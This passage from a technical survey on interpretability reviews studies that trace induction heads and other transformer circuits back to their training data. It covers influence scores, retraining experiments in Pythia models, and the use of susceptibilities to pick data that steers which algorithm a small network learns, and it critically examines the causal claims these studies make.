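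Finally, they reweighted the training data to test whether influence could predict the effect. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times with the same starting parameters and data order. In each run, they multiplied the loss on repeated pairs by four for a different 500-step period. In the unmodified run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight before step 1,500 delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming, while extra weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference to the timing. Extra weight after step 4,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. The influence between repeated tokens, measured in the unmodified run, had predicted in which periods the extra weight would help.

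The same examples can therefore speed up or delay a mechanism's formation depending on when they appear in training, much as the effect of blocking syntactic attention in BERT depended on timing. Scores computed only at the final checkpoint can miss this, and summing scores over the whole run may cancel out the opposing effects. The evidence comes from one small model, apparently with one run per period, and extra copying practice might be expected to help most just before copying heads normally form. That expectation doesn't as easily explain the delay from early practice. Repeating the runs with other seeds would show whether the delay is real.

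## Tracing a circuit to its training data and retraining to check

The influence scores described so far estimate how training data affects a model's predictions. To explain how a circuit formed, researchers need to know which data affected its parts. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) calculated the influence of training data on the function of a single attention head. They then retrained the model with the highest-scoring data removed or repeated.

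### From an attention head to its data

The method has five steps. In Pythia-14M they were:

1. Choose a head and find out when it forms. The strongest induction head was in layer 3, and its prefix-matching score rose mainly between steps 1,000 and 2,000.
2. Write a probe, a formula $f$ for how well the head does its supposed job. The model reads random tokens that repeat, and the probe adds up how much the head's output directly raises the logit of each token that should come next.
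3. Calculate influence using only the head's own parameters $\theta_h$. The score of a training sequence $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f^\top\, H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

where $H_h$ is the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature for those parameters. A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight should make the head copy more strongly.

4. Score every sequence from the period when the head formed, about a million in this case, and rank them.
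5. Retrain the model with the top tenth removed, or with extra copies of them. Do the same with random sequences as a control.

For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention to the preceding token, and the calculation covers only the parameters that produce queries and keys.

Restricting the calculation to one head takes less compute, but it leaves out the head's dependence on other components. Suppose the strength of copying is $uv$, where $u$ comes from the previous-token head and $v$ from the induction head. Text that increases $u$ improves copying, but a calculation restricted to the induction head varies only $v$, so it attributes none of the improvement to that text. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that adding up influence along the whole path would make it hard to tell which head the data had affected.

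The highest-ranked sequences were full of repetition. They included XML files with long blocks of encoded data, LaTeX, program code, database rows and one text that repeated "Aczg" over and over. The top 10% of sequences with positive scores accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

This list is weaker evidence about the head than it may seem, because the probe rewards copying in repeated sequences, and repetitive text would probably rank highly for any head that the probe suits. Comparing the rankings across heads is more informative. The rankings for three induction heads overlapped heavily with one another and much less with the rankings for three other heads, so the method had not simply picked out text that affects every head.

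### What retraining changed

Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, keeping the original settings, random seeds and data order. At every size, removing the top-ranked sequences delayed or weakened the induction head, and adding copies of them made it form sooner. Random removals and additions had no such effect. Results were similar for previous-token heads. The changes involved about a tenth of the scored sequences, or 12% for the copies added to the largest model.

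The researchers also tested whether the ranking only reflected the number of repeated phrases. They built a control set with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases as the top-ranked data, and matched it for subject area and entropy, a measure of how varied the tokens are. The top-ranked sequences still had a larger effect than the control set. Rankings from a probe that measured only where the head attended, and not what it copied, worked less well.

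This is good evidence that the selected data affected how quickly the heads formed. The altered models eventually reached similar scores, so the data didn't determine whether the heads formed. The rest of the corpus evidently contained enough repetition for them to form.

Induction heads also continued to develop in Pythia-14M when the researchers randomly masked 95% of the sequences in the formation window. The researchers suggest that the model accumulates evidence steadily and that the heads appear once it has trained on a critical number of tokens. A fixed number is hard to reconcile with the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to the timing of induction heads, which predicts that a model with batches one twentieth the size would need about three times as many steps but only 15% as many tokens. A simpler explanation for the masking result is that a random twentieth of a batch gives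 a noisier estimate of the same average gradient, so training should keep moving in roughly the same direction.

Tracing a single head can also miss changes in other heads. In Pythia-160M, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 under the intervention while other heads became stronger. The smaller Pythia-14M showed less of this compensation, with changes of at most about 0.1.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the patterns mattered apart from the texts that contained them. They had a language model extract about 900 templates from the 2,000 top-ranked sequences for Pythia-14M and write programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. In Pythia-160M, templates from Pythia-14M raised the score by 9.8%, compared with only 2.6% for templates from Pythia-160M itself. Induction heads in different models therefore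 seem to benefit from the same kinds of repetition, but the result also raises doubts about how well the method ranks data for larger models.

Chen and colleagues also applied the ranking to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The top-ranked texts included alphabetical word lists, strings of usernames and tables of monthly figures. They suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition. They did not retrain these models, so it is not known whether removing the texts would have changed the heads.

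### How much repetition an induction head needs

*Patterning* reports a more complete intervention on a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The researchers multiplied the loss on tokens that completed a repeated pair by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each weight. Induction heads almost never formed at a weight of 0, and they formed sooner and became stronger at weights of 2 and 4. Models trained with the ordinary weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

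This fits the Pythia results. The heads form late when the most repetitive tenth of the data is removed, because plenty of repetition remains elsewhere. If nearly all of the reward for completing repeated pairs is removed, there is little training pressure for them to form.

The researchers chose the tokens using susceptibilities, which measure how changes in a head's weights relate to the loss on each token. Computing enough of these took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. The susceptibilities added little in this case, since a text search can find most repeated pairs. Lee and colleagues used a simple definition of that kind when they reweighted repeated tokens.

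To find out what kind of repetition matters, Aoyama and colleagues generated training text with the word-pair statistics of real English and varied two quantities. Frequency, $p$, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, which was followed by some other token B. Reliability, $r$, is how often B follows again. They trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations and fitted a boundary between those that formed induction heads and those that didn't:

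$$r = 0.156\,p^{-0.378}$$

On this line, the best head's predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5. The required reliability is about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.5, but not when the two values were swapped, even though a repeated pair is completed at 5% of positions in both cases. The usual account of induction heads predicts this, because a head that always promotes B will usually be wrong if B follows the second A only one time in ten.

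The boundary was fitted to one set of models, so its accuracy on other data is unknown. Repetition also wasn't enough to give any head a high prefix-matching score when each token in the generated text was otherwise drawn independently of the one before, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some of these models showed signs of copying on other measures, so they may have learned to copy in a different way.

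Aoyama and colleagues report a finding that seems to conflict with the retraining experiments. Using ordinary English text, they varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made induction heads develop faster and end up stronger, but it had no statistically significant effect on when they started to develop. Chen, Luo and Pan found that repetitive data made the heads form sooner.

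The two results may describe the same change. Suppose a head's score starts rising from 0.1 at step 1,000 and reaches 0.4 at step 2,000. If extra repetition doubles that rate, the score reaches 0.4 at step 1,500 even though it started rising at the same time. Aoyama and colleagues would record a steeper slope, while someone comparing the scores at step 1,500 would conclude that the head had formed sooner. The correlation between repetition and starting time was −0.64, so an experiment with more settings might still find an effect on starting time.

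### Whether the heads cause in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning during the altered runs, as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. This score improved when their intervention strengthened induction heads and got worse when it weakened them. They describe this as "direct causal evidence" linking induction heads to in-context learning.

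The researchers intervened on the data, however, and not on the heads. If $D$ is the amount of repetitive data added, $I$ the strength of the induction heads and $S$ the improvement in in-context learning, a simple model of the experiment is

$$I = aD, \qquad S = bD + cI = (b+ac)D$$

The claim is that $c$ is greater than zero. But $I$ and $S$ will rise and fall together even if $c$ is zero, as long as the data affects each of them directly.

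A direct effect is quite plausible. Training on text with long repetitions can improve how the whole model uses earlier context, through its previous-token heads, its MLP blocks and any other route by which it can copy. The control with matched phrases doesn't rule this out, because the top-ranked data could be better for training all of these. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible.

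Ablating the traced head in Pythia-14M showed that its contribution to a copying test changed in line with its attention score. This shows that the head helps with copying, but the test used artificial sequences and did not measure the head's contribution to in-context learning on ordinary text. Ablating the induction heads in both the altered and unaltered models would be a better check. If the extra data helps only through these heads, its advantage should disappear.

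The claim may still be right for this score in small models, since Olsson and colleagues' ablations supported it in small attention-only transformers. But in the HAPAX experiment, the jump in a similar score mostly reflected copying. Evidence about this score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can learn a new task from examples.

### Adding copying practice without improving the behaviour

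Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested few-shot tasks directly. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, some with short copying exercises mixed in. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens, either in the same order or in reverse. A third version mixed the two. The chance of inserting an exercise before a natural passage fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero by the end. All models of the same size trained for the same number of steps.

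The exercises made little difference to average scores on 14 standard benchmarks. The researchers also tested the models on 19 simpler tasks, in which the model sees ten examples and has to infer a rule, such as capitalizing a word or choosing the next item in a series. Models trained with and without the exercises performed similarly on these tasks at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text was clearly better.

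Sabry and Belz conclude that the exercises reliably increased induction-head activity without reliably improving in-context learning. Their measurements support the first claim only at the two smaller sizes, where induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network and slightly more layers contained one. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had the higher peak score, and 12 of its layers had a head with a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the model given forward copying exercises. The natural-text model also did better on the simple tasks, as one would expect if the heads helped.

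To find out whether the models relied on these heads, the researchers ablated the highest-scoring induction head in each layer and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads. These are the changes in average accuracy on the 19 simple tasks, as a percentage of each intact model's accuracy:

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads ablated | Natural text, random heads ablated | Forward copying added, induction heads ablated | Forward copying added, random heads ablated |
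|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy in every case, so these heads contributed to the behaviour. Accuracy fell most in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz infer that the copying exercises produced more redundant heads.

The comparison with random heads makes this less certain. At 0.5 billion parameters, ablating induction heads did 10.4 percentage points more damage than ablating random heads in the natural-text model, but 14.1 points more in the model with forward copying. By that measure, the model with forward copying relied more on its induction heads. The 17% improvement from ablating random heads in the smallest model also suggests that the results are noisy.

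The study also cannot separate the effect of the heads from the effect of replacing natural text with exercises. At every size, models trained with exercises were worse at predicting natural text. At 1 billion parameters, their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 14.9, compared with 14.1 without exercises. Seeing less natural text may have made them worse at the simple tasks for reasons unrelated to induction.

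Even so, the results at the two smaller sizes show that forming more induction heads, or forming them earlier, doesn't guarantee better few-shot learning. This is consistent with the improved loss-based score in Pythia, because the two studies measured different abilities.

### Choosing data to select an algorithm

*Patterning* also describes a way to work backwards from a desired change in a model to the training data that should produce it. Let $dh$ be a list of small changes to the weights of training examples, and $d\mu$ the resulting changes in some measurements of the model's internal structure. If $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities that relates them, then

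$$d\mu = \chi\,dh \qquad\text{and}\qquad dh = \chi^{+}d\mu$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, which gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. Suppose one measurement rises by 3 per unit of extra weight on a first example and by 4 per unit on a second. To raise it by 1, the method adds 0.12 to the first weight and 0.16 to the second, since $3\times0.12+4\times0.16=1$.

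The researchers applied this to the bracket task described earlier, in which networks with perfect training accuracy follow either a counting rule or a nesting rule. When two solutions have equal loss, learning should favour the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). Data that raises the LLC of the nesting solution should therefore produce more networks that count, and vice versa.

Susceptibilities were measured for 1,024 training strings in networks that followed each rule, and two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, which are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, were expected to raise the LLC of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one type than the other, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of their length. These were expected to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Both rules reject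 both kinds of string, so adding more of them gives the network no evidence about which rule is correct.

The researchers replaced many of the invalid training strings with one kind or the other and trained 100 networks on each dataset. The nesting rule rejects all of the unfamiliar test strings and the counting rule accepts them, so the average share rejected shows which rule the networks tended to follow:

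| Training data | Expected effect | Unfamiliar strings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | More counting | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | More nesting | 49.7% |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and the first almost eliminated the nesting rule. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since there were 100 networks per dataset, covering ten seeds and ten data orders.

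The evidence for the proposed reason is mixed. When the researchers recalculated the LLC of existing networks on the "almost nested" data, it rose for those that followed the nesting rule and hardly changed for those that counted, as predicted. On the "almost equal" data, the LLC fell in all the networks, most of all in those that followed the nesting rule, although the data was supposed to raise it in the counting networks. This still shifted the balance towards nesting. The researchers suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a calculation that assumes small ones.

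Another explanation doesn't involve the LLC. In an "almost equal" string, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at many positions, so a network that checks for nesting can detect the error at any of them, while a network that counts has to detect a difference of only two in the final total. In an "almost nested" string, the nesting error appears only in the last two positions, so a nesting check loses that advantage. Someone who understood the two rules might have chosen the same strings without measuring any susceptibilities. A comparison with strings chosen that way would show how much the method adds.

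The experiment is a stricter test than making a known circuit form sooner. The researchers used measurements from finished networks both to choose new training data and to predict which rule the retrained networks would follow on strings in neither dataset.

### Even spread and peaks in influence

Chen and colleagues also divided the formation window in Pythia-14M into 100-step blocks and found that high-influence sequences were spread evenly across them, although the induction head appeared suddenly. This seems to contradict the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that influence between repeated tokens rises sharply as induction heads form.

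The two groups measured different things. Chen and colleagues used a single set of parameters to score every training sequence, and dated each score by the step at which the model was originally trained on that sequence. Lee and colleagues kept the text fixed and recalculated its influence at successive checkpoints, so their dates refer to the state of the model.

A simple example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose one sequence in ten is repetitive, and training on such a sequence lowers a head's score by 1 unit at step 1,000 but raises it by 5 units at step 4,000. Other sequences have no effect. If a researcher scores all the data using the checkpoint from step 4,000, every batch has an average influence of +0.5, regardless of when the model trained on it. If the researcher scores one batch using each checkpoint, its average influence rises from −0.1 at step 1,000 to +0.5 at step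 4,000.

Pythia's training data was shuffled, so each block of 100 steps should contain about the same share of repetitive text, and scoring the data with fixed parameters should give an even spread. The even spread shows that no unusual batch of data triggered the transition. Chen and colleagues suggest that the data put constant pressure on the model to learn induction, but the even spread doesn't show that this pressure was equally strong at every step.

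Their replacement experiment has the same limitation. They replaced the high-influence sequences at steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-influence sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three sets worked better than random sequences. But the model read each set at the same stage of training, so the experiment tested whether the sequences' origin mattered without testing whether the timing did. Timing did matter when Lee and colleagues changed the period in which repeated tokens had extra weight, with effects ranging from delaying induction heads to speeding them up.

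The measures also differ because one tracks a single head's contribution to copying, while the other tracks how the losses on different tokens vary together when all the parameters change. Even if both groups had used the same checkpoints, their curves might not have peaked at the same time.

Chen and colleagues varied the timing of insertions slightly. Adding natural high-influence sequences gradually between steps 900 and 1,400 worked better than adding them all after step 900. They attribute this to gradual insertion disrupting training less, but the model may also have been better able to learn from the sequences added later. One could distinguish these explanations by inserting the same set in one block at several steps and recalculating its influence on the head at each step.
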